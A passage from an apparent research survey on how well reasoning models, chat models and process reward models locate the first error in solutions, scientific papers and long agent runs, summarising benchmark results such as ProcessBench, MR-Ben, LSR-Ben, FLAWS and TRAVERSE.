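| Model | One step: error detected (%) | One step: correct step rejected (%) | Whole solution: error located (%) | Whole solution: correct solution rejected (%) | Whole solution: balanced F1 |
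|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 92.0 | 10.4 | 68.0 | 40.4 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7 | 29.6 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat) | 82.7 | 11.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 | 51 |

o4-mini leads by about ten points when it has to locate the error, so here a reasoning model does have an advantage on planted errors. It still rejected 40% of the untouched solutions. Its result on single steps makes this less surprising. A checker that wrongly rejects 10.4% of correct steps, each independently, would raise at least one false alarm in 76% of 13-step solutions.

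Mittal and Arike also looked at which altered steps o4-mini wrongly accepted in the first task. It detected 93% of the changed numbers and 95% of the changed operators, such as "add 19*x*" altered to "subtract 19*x*". It detected only 81% of the moderate rewrites, which change much of the wording but keep the topic. There were 37 of those, so the difference comes from a few misses. The steps o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. A checker can compare a symbol with earlier lines, but it has to understand a sentence such as "now we can cancel" before it can find an error in it.

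The number of steps made almost no difference to whether o4-mini caught the error. Solutions averaged 14.4 steps when it did and 14.8 when it didn't. Few of these solutions are long, so this result doesn't conflict with the decline that He and colleagues saw on traces of several thousand tokens.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) examined how a whole chain of reasoning affects judgements of the final answer. Weak judges often overrated wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges used the reasoning more selectively, but high-quality reasoning towards a wrong answer still misled them. The study scored verdicts on answers, so it doesn't show whether fluency also makes a faulty step harder to locate.

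The evidence on tone is weaker. On PRMBench, R1 and the Qwen PRM scored higher on confident falsehoods than on ordinary ones, while o1-mini and GPT-4o scored slightly lower. These results are no evidence that a confident tone hides errors in general. However, the two sets contain different errors, and the confident ones come later in the solution (step 11.4 on average, versus 8.0). A better test would put the same false claim in the same place, stated once tentatively and once confidently.

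### Errors behind a right answer

A correct final answer removes an easy reason to reject a trace. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested how much judges depend on the final answer in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). They took 720 correct solutions by two small Qwen3.5 models and used a program to make four altered versions of each. Three reasoning models judged every version three times, with a majority deciding. The table shows the percentage of solutions the judges accepted.

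| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | R1-distilled Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| One number changed near the middle, right answer | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted, right answer | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Final answer changed, reasoning untouched | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Same wrong answer put throughout the solution | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

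The changed number in the middle had no measurable effect on any of the judges, even for the Portuguese school examinations. Solutions to those had a median length of 3,700 tokens, compared with 12,000 or more for the other problems, so length alone doesn't explain the misses.

Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps used the altered number. If no later step did, a judge could reasonably have treated it as a slip that left the argument intact. The result is good evidence that these judges overlook isolated wrong numbers, but weaker evidence that they overlook faulty arguments.

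When only the final answer was wrong, it contradicted the reasoning, and the two larger judges usually noticed. When the same wrong value appeared throughout, there was no contradiction, and they accepted more of the solutions even though these contained more false statements. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these consistent wrong answers when they were within 1% of the right value, but only 26% when they were more than twice the right value. Taşaltı and colleagues used no chat models as judges, so the experiment doesn't show whether long reasoning reduces this dependence on the answer.

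*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested reasoning models on solutions that reach a valid answer by invalid reasoning. The models solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. They also judged at least 90.5% of solutions correctly when both the answer and the reasoning were valid, and at least 97.4% when both were invalid. When the answer was valid but the reasoning was invalid, the best model, Claude Fable 5, judged 83.4% correctly. The models mostly noticed circular reasoning, but many had trouble with steps in the wrong order, and all of them did poorly when part of the reasoning was missing. PRMs failed in similar ways.

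A false reference answer can even lead a model to accept a solution whose error it is able to find. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested seven models on 82 faulty physics solutions with wrong answers. The models checked the same solutions with no reference answer and with the wrong answer presented as known to be correct. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions without a reference and 19% with the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. In 177 cases, a model located the first error exactly without a reference, but in 55% of these it accepted the solution when given the false reference. The errors occurred naturally, so artificial planting doesn't explain the effect.

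### Missing steps and silent assumptions

Mittal and Arike also deleted 10% to 70% of the middle steps from their solutions and asked the models to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the reasoning model o4-mini gave an average of 2.9, about the same as GPT-4.1 at 3.0, while DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see the full solution and the deleted steps. In medicine, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) likewise found missing steps harder to detect than wrong doses or units.

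A checker may overlook a gap in a proof because it supplies the missing step itself. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof by QwQ-32B that combines two facts to reach a conclusion but omits the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. The missing rule was in the problem, so the conclusion was still true. Filling gaps this way is more harmful when the rule the checker supplies is false.

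Consider a problem that asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 have a square divisible by 16. A solution might run as follows:

1. If *n* is a multiple of 8, then *n*² is a multiple of 64, and therefore of 16.
2. The numbers we want are therefore the multiples of 8.
3. There are 12 multiples of 8 up to 100, so the answer is 12.

Step 1 is true, step 2 reads like a restatement of it, and the count in step 3 is right. But step 2 assumes the converse of step 1, that *n* must be a multiple of 8 whenever *n*² is divisible by 16. This is false for *n* = 4, since 4² = 16. The numbers with the required property are the multiples of 4, so the answer is 25.

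To catch the error, a checker has to write out the claim that step 2 needs, notice that it is the converse of step 1, and then look for a number whose square is divisible by 16 but that isn't a multiple of 8. Trying 8, 16 and 24 won't help, because they are all multiples of 8. A long reasoning phase gives a model room for this search, but the model will search only if it treats step 2 as a new claim.

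A checker could also solve the problem itself, get 25 and conclude that something is wrong. That shortcut fails if the problem asks about squares divisible by 64 instead, because the same three steps, without the last few words of step 1, then give the right answer. The converse is true in this case, since 64 = 2⁶ and *n* must therefore contain at least three factors of 2, but step 2 still gives no reason for it. ProcessBench's annotators counted a missing justification as an error, whereas the annotators for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* did not mark a plausible claim as false just because it lacked support. The same verdict on step 2 could therefore be right under one set of labels and wrong under the other.

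### Valid steps flagged as errors

A checker that flags every gap will also reject valid work that is brief or unusual. In *SLMJury*, 35% to 40% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges, limited to 10 tokens, were rejections of correct answers, and the rest were acceptances of wrong ones. On competition problems, the judges occasionally rejected correct solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations.

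o1-mini and R1 both scored 100 on PRMBench's alternative solutions, which suggests that a different method isn't enough to cause false alarms. But each model was tested on only about ten solutions, and a checker that approved everything would also score well. The solutions were also written by QwQ, so they may look ordinary to another language model.

Language models may have more trouble judging human writing. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compared language models' direct judgements with a consequence-based scoring method on research-level mathematics. The judges were more likely than the scoring method to rate correct solutions above average when language models had written them, and less likely when people had. The judges may therefore reward a familiar style as well as sound mathematics.

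Telling a judge to accept brief arguments would create a different problem, because wrong solutions can also be brief. The same study examined 112 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-120b had rated above average as a judge but below average with the consequence-based method. Of these, 71% skipped reasoning they needed to justify, so a checker can't use brevity alone to decide whether a step is sound. The study selected these cases because the judge had overrated them, so the 71% figure doesn't measure how often brief solutions are wrong.

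A false alarm can also come with a detailed explanation. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* gave its seven models correct solutions and a wrong answer described as known to be correct. The models flagged a share of solutions 58 percentage points higher than when they were given the true reference. In 83% of the new false alarms, the model blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the final answer.

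## Tests in science, logic, medicine and code

Most of the traces discussed so far are mathematical, and so is most of the data that critics learn from. Errors are unusually easy to locate in mathematics, because a checker can often redo a calculation or test a claim by plugging in a number. In medicine, a checker may need a fact that the problem doesn't give, and a research paper has no numbered steps.

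Reasoning models might still beat chat models outside mathematics, because their training is broad. Critics trained only on mathematical solutions might not work in other fields, even if reasoning models do.

### Seven subjects in MR-Ben

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method of MR-GSM8K to seven subjects. Three chat models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium) answered questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and programming. Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree marked the first faulty step in each of the 5,975 solutions and explained the error. Two people labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled any disagreement.

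Like MR-GSM8K, the test uses MR-Score:

MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × share of errors located + *w*₃ × share of errors located and correctly explained

MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well a checker's verdicts on whole solutions match the labels. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing. Zeng and colleagues chose the MR-Score weights to spread the models' scores apart, so ten points of MR-Score aren't equivalent to ten points of balanced F1.

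| Subject | GPT-4o (chat) | o1-mini (reasoning) | o1-preview (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 42.6 | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Physics | 45.5 | 56.0 | 62.2 |
| Chemistry | 48.2 | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Biology | 48.3 | 45.8 | 54.1 |
| Medicine | 47.9 | 45.9 | 54.3 |
| Logic | 31.9 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Programming | 56.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 |

o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points in mathematics, the same lead as on ProcessBench. Its lead was 10 points in physics and 7 in chemistry, and in the other four subjects it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o. If Zeng and colleagues had tested only o1-mini, the advantage of reasoning models would have looked like an advantage in calculation.

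o1-preview beat GPT-4o in every subject, though its lead was also largest in mathematics (27 points) and smallest in biology and medicine (about 6 each). o1-mini is the smaller of the two o1 models and may know fewer biological and medical facts. That wouldn't explain its low score in logic, where the questions depend much less on outside knowledge.

Zeng and colleagues also gave four chat models 100 faulty solutions from each subject and told them that the solutions were wrong. This raised the share of errors that Llama3-70B located from 14.5% to 34.6%, but GPT-4-Turbo's share rose only from 40.9% to 41.6%. Llama3-70B had been accepting many faulty solutions whose errors it could locate once told they were wrong, while GPT-4-Turbo had trouble finding the step that contained the error.

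### What thinking adds in each subject

*LSR-Ben*, which ran seven models with thinking off and on, provides a cleaner comparison than the one between GPT-4o and the o1 models. Its 3,595 solutions cover four sciences (physics, chemistry, biology and computer science) and five kinds of logical reasoning:

- deductive, where the solver works out what follows from stated premises
- inductive, where the solver finds the rule behind examples made of lists of numbers
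- abductive, where the solver looks for the root cause of an observation
- analogical, where the solver picks the story most like a given one
- mixed, where a question may need several kinds of reasoning

Fifteen language models wrote the solutions, which average 13.7 steps. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution and recorded its type. If they disagreed, they had up to two rounds to read one another's reasons and change their labels. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions because no two annotators agreed or because the annotators found no error in a solution with a wrong answer.

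The table gives balanced F1 on the first-error task. The LSR-Ben scores are averages over the nine subjects.

| Model | ProcessBench, thinking off | ProcessBench, thinking on | LSR-Ben, thinking off | LSR-Ben, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
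| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 75.7 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |

With thinking on, the four Qwen3 models score within three points of one another on ProcessBench but are spread over 13 points on LSR-Ben. Thinking nearly makes up for a model's small size in mathematics, but much less so in the other subjects. It added almost 20 points to Qwen3-4B's score on ProcessBench and only 3 on LSR-Ben. GPT-5.5 gained about the same on both tests, and Gemini and DeepSeek gained very little on either.

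The average gain from thinking across the seven models, calculated from the published scores, varied widely by subject. It was about 10 points in physics and inductive reasoning, 9 in chemistry and 7 in computer science, close to the 10-point gain on ProcessBench. It was about 4 points in biology and deductive reasoning, 2 in mixed reasoning, and zero in analogical and abductive reasoning. Abductive results differed sharply between models, with GPT-5.5 gaining 15 points and Qwen3-4B falling from 19.0 to 5.8.

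This resembles o1-mini's results on MR-Ben, where scores also rose in physics and chemistry but not in biology. A likely reason is that thinking helps most when a checker has something to compute. Nearly half of the errors in LSR-Ben's chemistry solutions are miscalculations, compared with 5% in biology. The inductive problems contain few miscalculations, but a checker can still test the proposed rule on the examples.

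The pattern is not universal, since most models scored lower on DeltaBench's mathematics problems than on the whole set.

There is little evidence on problems that include images. For *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into worked solutions to illustrated questions in science, mathematics and everyday knowledge. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 54.0 at finding the first error, and the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53.8. QVQ, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, scored only 15.5, below the 24.8 of the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Xu and colleagues had used a Gemini model to remove cases where it could easily tell wrong steps from right ones, which may have lowered both Gemini scores. These results show no advantage for reasoning models, but they cover only two early ones.

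### Critics trained on mathematics

The PRM results in LSR-Ben directly test whether training on mathematics carries over to science and logic. The science and logic columns below show averages calculated from the published scores. The last two models were prompted with thinking turned off.

| Model | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben, science | LSR-Ben, logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 42 | 33 |
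| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | 31 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 28 | 26 |
| VersaPRM (8 billion parameters, broader training) | 51.5 | 30 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 55 | 56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.6 | 24 | 21 |

The largest Qwen PRM and DeepSeek-V3.2 score almost the same in mathematics, but DeepSeek leads by about 18 points across the nine other subjects. Two checkers with similar scores on ProcessBench can therefore perform very differently elsewhere. Llama-3.3-70B, a general chat model, also lost about 30 points, so narrow training can't explain the whole drop. LSR-Ben's solutions are longer than those in ProcessBench, and many come from newer models.

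The PRMs failed mainly by accepting errors. In biology, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B accepted 94% of the correct solutions and located 20% of the errors. The four best PRMs accepted the faulty step and every step before it in 53% of the faulty solutions, while the four best language models did so in 27%. The language models more often flagged a sound step before the real error, which they did in 29% of cases.

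For PRMs that give only a number for each step, the researchers set a separate cutoff in every subject, using 40 labelled solutions. Universal-PRM-7B still scored far below its result in mathematics, so a badly chosen cutoff doesn't explain the difference.

VersaPRM, whose training data include subjects such as law and economics, beat the much larger 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM in biology (44.3 against 33.6) and abductive reasoning (40.0 against 8.5). It scored 18 to 25 points lower in physics, chemistry and deductive reasoning. Broader data helped in some areas but did not produce a generally good critic.

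### Step labels from planning problems

Training a critic for other subjects requires labelled traces, and hiring experts in medicine or biology to label them is expensive. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) created labels automatically from planning problems, such as stacking blocks, delivering parcels and the Tower of Hanoi. A formal description of each problem lists which actions are possible and what they change, so a planning program can work out whether an action leads towards the goal.

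One of their eleven problem types, Rooms, shows how the labels work. An agent must turn off the lights in several rooms, and each door breaks after the agent goes through it. Suppose the agent is in room A, the lights are on in A and B, and a single door connects the two.

1. Turning off the light in A is part of the best plan and gets a reward of 1.
2. Going straight to B breaks the door and leaves A's light on for good. This is a dead end and gets 0.25.
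3. Going to room C, to which A has no door, is impossible and gets 0.

An action that the agent later has to undo gets 0.5, and a valid but roundabout one gets 0.75. A program turns each action into a sentence, so the plan reads like a reasoning trace. The labels are exact, unlike those that depend on whether a model's continuations succeed. But they measure progress as well as validity, since a roundabout action is not an error.

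Pisano and Navigli produced nearly a million such steps. They trained PRMs on mathematical data alone and on the same data mixed with an equal number of planning samples. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was already a PRM, so they only trained it further on planning. The table gives balanced F1 before and after adding the planning data. The last column is the average across biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic.

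| PRM | ProcessBench | MR-Ben, mathematics | MR-Ben, other five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 → 73.6 | 55.5 → 56.1 | 28.2 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 47.5 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on PRM800K | 46.9 → 49.3 | 39.3 → 44.4 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 25.8 → 43.2 | 4.6 → 18.4 |

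Before training on the planning data, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 55.5 in mathematics and about half that across the other subjects. This is better evidence of poor transfer than the drop from ProcessBench to LSR-Ben, because MR-Ben used the same three chat models to write solutions and the same annotation process in every subject. The model's scores were again lower in medicine (23.5), biology (22.8) and logic (19.0) than in physics (36.4) and chemistry (39.5).

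Adding planning data to the mathematical training data raised every PRM's scores outside mathematics, by 4 to 14 points. For the three PRMs trained from scratch, however, the mixed training set was twice as large as the purely mathematical one, and Pisano and Navigli did not test whether the same amount of extra mathematical data would have helped as much. A PRM trained only on planning data did worse on most tests, so planning data work best as a supplement to mathematical data.

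LSR-Ben independently tested the strongest of these models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose from 26.5 to 28.8 with the planning data. It improved by 7 points in computer science and mixed reasoning but lost 8 in inductive reasoning. The average gain is small, and the PRM remains far behind the best language models.

### Missing knowledge and disputed labels

A checker that lacks the relevant facts can't recognise a false one, however carefully it checks. This may explain part of the PRMs' weakness on LSR-Ben. The four best PRMs missed 67% of the errors that came from false outside knowledge, compared with 53% of all errors. The four best language models missed 29% of the false-knowledge errors and 27% of all errors, so false facts were only slightly harder for them than errors in general.

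A PRM's base model also seems to matter. Of the two PRMs trained on PRM800K and planning data, the one built on the general model Llama-3.1-8B did worse in mathematics than the one built on the specialised Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but better in biology (36.6 against 27.1) and medicine (35.5 against 30.0). This may be because Llama knows more about these two subjects.

But missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. LSR-Ben's deductive problems come from a dataset designed so that the premises contain everything a solver needs, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored only 36.7 on them. The rules of Rooms are just as self-contained, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted every correct trace but located only 9.5% of the errors. Training on the other ten kinds of planning problem raised its balanced F1 on Rooms from 17.3 to 90.3. The PRM could learn this kind of checking, so it probably failed earlier because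 its training hadn't covered it.

With thinking off, GPT-5.5 had a different weakness. It missed only 15.5% of the knowledge errors but 43.2% of the miscalculations. It evidently had much of the knowledge it needed, but it missed the errors that a written calculation would expose.

Some apparent failures may also come from noisy labels. Even after discussion, all three LSR-Ben annotators agreed on only 72% of the mixed-reasoning solutions and 76% of those in biology and deductive reasoning, compared with 87% in physics and 92% in inductive reasoning. The four subjects in which thinking helped most are among the five with the highest agreement. Noisy labels could hide part of the benefit of thinking in the other subjects, or clear-cut errors may be easier for both people and models to find. The published results can't separate these explanations.

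Label noise probably isn't the main reason GPT-5.5 objected to so many solutions labeled correct. With thinking off, it accepted between 56% and 75% of them, depending on the subject. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted more in every subject, including 93% in biology, where GPT-5.5 accepted 65%. If the annotators had overlooked many errors, Gemini would probably have objected more often too, unless it is more lenient.

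### Locating a bug in a program

In MR-Ben's programming part, each line of code counts as a step, and locating a bug means naming the first line that goes wrong. The 238 programs average 32.5 lines, and the first error comes at about line 14. GPT-4o did best in programming, even though a random guess is less likely to be right there than in the other subjects, where solutions have five to seven steps.

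A model that is good at writing code isn't necessarily good at finding bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a chat model trained heavily on code, scored 8.4 on the programming part, while the much smaller general model Llama3-8B scored 15.8.

A bug often has no single location. Consider a program that adds up a list whose positions are numbered from 0:

1. Set *end* to the length of the list.
2. Set *i* and *total* to 0.
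3. While *i* is less than or equal to *end*, add item *i* to *total* and increase *i* by 1.

With five items, the program tries to read item 5, which doesn't exist. A programmer could fix this by setting *end* to one less than the length in line 1, or by changing "less than or equal to" to "less than" in line 3. MR-Ben's guidelines define the first error as the step after which the correct result can no longer be reached. By that rule the error is in line 3, because line 1 would have been harmless with a different condition there. A checker that identifies line 1 as the error has found the same bug but gets no credit for locating it.

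### Errors in scientific papers

A research paper has no numbered steps, and one error can affect passages many pages apart. Researchers have collected natural errors from withdrawn papers and from public comments on published ones, but retraction notes are often vague about what was wrong. Son and colleagues (2025) had people annotate such errors and obtained 91 from 83 papers.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors instead, which allowed them to build a much larger test. They used machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference and proceeded in four steps:

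1. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed a paper's main claims.
2. For each claim, the same model altered the text to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it.
3. A fresh copy of the model removed invalid and easy errors.
4. Another fresh copy searched the altered paper, and the researchers discarded any error it found.

After conversion back to PDF, 713 altered papers remained, each with one planted error. In a manual check of 118 errors, 97% of GPT-5's and 90% of Gemini's were valid.

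Checkers read the PDF and could quote up to ten passages, starting with the most serious. A passage counted as correct if a language model judged that it matched the planted error, or if its wording was close enough to an affected passage. The measure of wording was

similarity = 1 − (word changes needed to turn one passage into the other / length of the longer passage)

and a score above 0.5 was enough. Two 20-word passages that differ in eight words have a similarity of 0.6 and would match. The checker didn't have to explain the error.

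| Model | First guess (%) | Three guesses (%) | Ten guesses (%) | Passages usually quoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 4 |

Much of GPT-5's lead comes from making more guesses. With three guesses, it was 3.5 points ahead of Gemini, and with ten, 19 points ahead, but Gemini usually stopped at four. A reviewer who checked only one passage per paper would find the planted error less than a tenth of the time with any of these models.

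Xi and colleagues selected errors that were hard to find, so the scores are low by design. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 and Gemini each found about half of their own remaining errors, and Xi and colleagues removed every error the models found. The models had an easier task at that stage, because they read the source text and knew that someone had put an error in a claim. Still, GPT-5's 39.1% is its score on these harder errors, so it can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5 would find an ordinary serious mistake.

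GPT-5 also located 30.9% of its own planted errors in the final test, although an earlier copy had missed every one of them. The more lenient matching may explain some of these. Others are probably errors that GPT-5 finds only on some attempts, as gpt-oss-120b did with the Olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify.

Every paper in FLAWS contains a planted error, so the results don't show how often the models would raise serious objections to a sound paper. The published originals could serve only as a rough control, because peer-reviewed papers also contain mistakes. Some of the passages counted as wrong guesses may have contained such mistakes.

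## Finding the first mistake in long agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task with tools such as a command line or a search engine. Its run produces a trace of numbered steps, each usually containing a thought, an action and an observation (the tool's output). The observations give a checker evidence that a written solution lacks, such as the output of a failed test.

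That evidence often comes long after the mistake. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix the spacing of subfigures in the plotting library matplotlib. At step 5 it was reading the code for the SubFigure class. At step 6 it decided the fault must be in another class, GridSpec, and searched for that instead. The search did no harm, but the agent had adopted a wrong diagnosis, which it first stated in full at step 17.

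A mistake also doesn't have to ruin a run, because the agent may notice a failing test and go back. TRAVERSE, a benchmark released in September 2026, identifies a first mistake in 1,122 of 2,518 runs. The agent still solved the task in about 30% of those 1,122 runs.

### TRAVERSE

TRAVERSE contains 1,423 long agent runs with a total of 44,341 steps. Of these runs, 600 are in software engineering, 721 in computer use (tasks in a Linux terminal) and 102 in science (analysis of biological data). The agents failed in 885 of the 1,423 runs. The judge models have to find the first error in a run.

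TRAVERSE defines a mistake as a thought or action that changes the state of the task, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, leads the work in the wrong direction, and contributes to the failure. An observation is never a mistake, so a judge that names the step where an error message appears is right only if the agent also made a mistake in that step.

Annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (kappa corrects for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.77 for whether a run had failed. In the science part, the labelling page showed annotators suggestions from language models, which may have increased agreement.

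The table gives the results of six frontier judges. The shares of correct runs accepted are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Software: correct runs accepted (%) | Software: exact step (%) | Software: within three steps (%) | Computer use: correct runs accepted (%) | Computer use: exact step (%) | Computer use: within three steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 26.8 | 45.8 | 30 | 29.9 | 53.2 |
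| GPT-5.5 | 45 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 21 | 32.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 46 | 19.1 | 32.4 | 38 | 22.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61 | 17.9 | 31.5 | 28 | 27.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 66 | 12.1 | 30.7 | 42 | 32.2 | 54.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 49 | 24.6 | 41.9 |

No judge located the first mistake in more than a third of the failed runs in either domain. GPT-5.5 had the highest exact score in computer use, but it wrongly flagged mistakes in about four in five of the correct runs. The best judges reached a balanced F1 of only about 35 in software and 36 in computer use, compared with about 86 for the strongest open models on ProcessBench.

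TRAVERSE concludes that detecting a failed run is much easier than locating the mistake. Its detection scores, which use ordinary F1, reach 88.2 in computer use, but three quarters of those runs failed, so a judge that rejected every run would score about 86. In software, rejecting every run would score about 68, and only GPT-5.5 does better, with 69.9. The science runs support the claim more strongly, since GPT-5.5 scores 80.0 there and rejecting every run would score about 54.

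### Near misses and long runs

GPT-5.5's score on software runs more than doubles, from 21.9% to 48.7%, when answers within three steps of the first mistake count as correct. Some of the gain is luck, because this tolerance covers up to seven steps and the median failed software run has only 23. If mistakes were spread evenly over a run of that length, a uniformly random guess would fall within three steps about 28% of the time. GPT-5.5 scores well above that, so it often finds roughly where the run went wrong.

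A judge that names a step near the first mistake can still help a programmer, who can read a few steps on either side. But if a program rewinds the agent to just before the named step and that step comes after the mistake, the mistake stays in the run.

The judges did better on the science runs, where GPT-5.5 located 63.2% of the first mistakes. Failed runs there average about 12 steps, compared with 28 in software and 35 in computer use, but the tasks differ as well as the lengths. TRAVERSE reports that judges were also furthest off on the longest runs within each domain, but the paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Wrong guesses also tend to land further from the true step in longer runs simply because there are more steps to choose from.

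*AgentProcessBench* gives better evidence on length. On the longest quarter of runs in each of its four datasets, models were 11 to 22 points less accurate at naming the first error, but only 4 to 13 points less accurate at labelling individual steps. Harder tasks may still account for part of both drops.

### Why step accuracy is higher

*AgentProcessBench* covers 1,000 runs by five models on 200 tasks, including web research and customer service. Human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. They used "neutral" for reasonable exploration that made little progress, such as opening a link that turned out to be dead. After a wrong step, they also labelled the later steps that depended on it as wrong, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

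This last rule explains much of the gap between the best model's 81.6% on steps and its 65.8% on first errors. Suppose a run has ten steps, the first error is in step 4, and every later step depends on that error. A judge that notices the problem only at step 6 will mislabel steps 4 and 5 and get the other eight right. Its step accuracy is 80%, but it gets no credit for locating the first error.

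The two scores also weight runs differently. Step accuracy pools all the steps, so long runs count for more. First-error accuracy counts each run once, and a judge gets credit for accepting an error-free run. A weak judge can therefore score higher on first-error accuracy. On one set of short question-answering runs, Llama-3.1-8B labelled 34.6% of the steps correctly but gave the right first-error answer for 53.6% of the runs.

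### What thinking adds

TRAVERSE lists its judges by model name without their thinking settings, so it can't show whether thinking longer helps. *AgentProcessBench* tested eight pairs of models with and without thinking. The scores are averages over its four datasets.

| Model | Step accuracy, without → with thinking (%) | First-error accuracy, without → with thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3 → 81.6 | 55.0 → 65.8 |
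| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4 → 75.9 | 56.8 → 62.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 → 72.8 | 55.2 → 59.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1 → 71.0 | 58.3 → 57.5 |
| Qwen3-30B (2507 versions) | 65.0 → 68.5 | 43.9 → 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 → 63.2 | 40.7 → 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507 versions) | 58.9 → 60.0 | 44.4 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 → 58.8 | 38.9 → 44.1 |

Thinking added an average of 3 points to step accuracy and about 5 to first-error accuracy. Gemini gained the most, 11 points, but more than half of that came from one dataset of multi-turn tool use, where its score rose from 40.8% to 64.0%. Thinking also kept Gemini's scores relatively stable on the longest runs, where the version without thinking did much worse.

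These gains may understate the value of reasoning, because every model was prompted to analyse the steps one by one before giving its labels, so even the models without thinking wrote out some reasoning. Some pairs are also not clean comparisons. For example, the thinking and non-thinking 2507 versions of Qwen3 are separate models, whereas the original Qwen3-8B can run in both modes.

Earlier evidence also suggested that reasoning models had no great advantage on agent runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Neither o1 nor R1 was accurate enough for practical use.

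In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026), the reasoning model o3 was no better than GPT-4.1 at locating errors in agent runs. The test used 311 runs from Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, in which an agent plays a text game. Each run had one planted error. o3 located 56.3% of the errors, GPT-4.1 58.8% and the newer Claude Sonnet 5 57.2%. On the Olympiad proofs in Hard2Verify, o3 had led GPT-4.1 by 36 points. The kind of error could explain the difference, since exposing a false step in a proof often takes a long derivation, while an agent's false claim may contradict something it observed a few steps earlier. In one of these runs, the agent declares that a book is ready to be placed although it hasn't found the book.

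### Scout, a small trained judge

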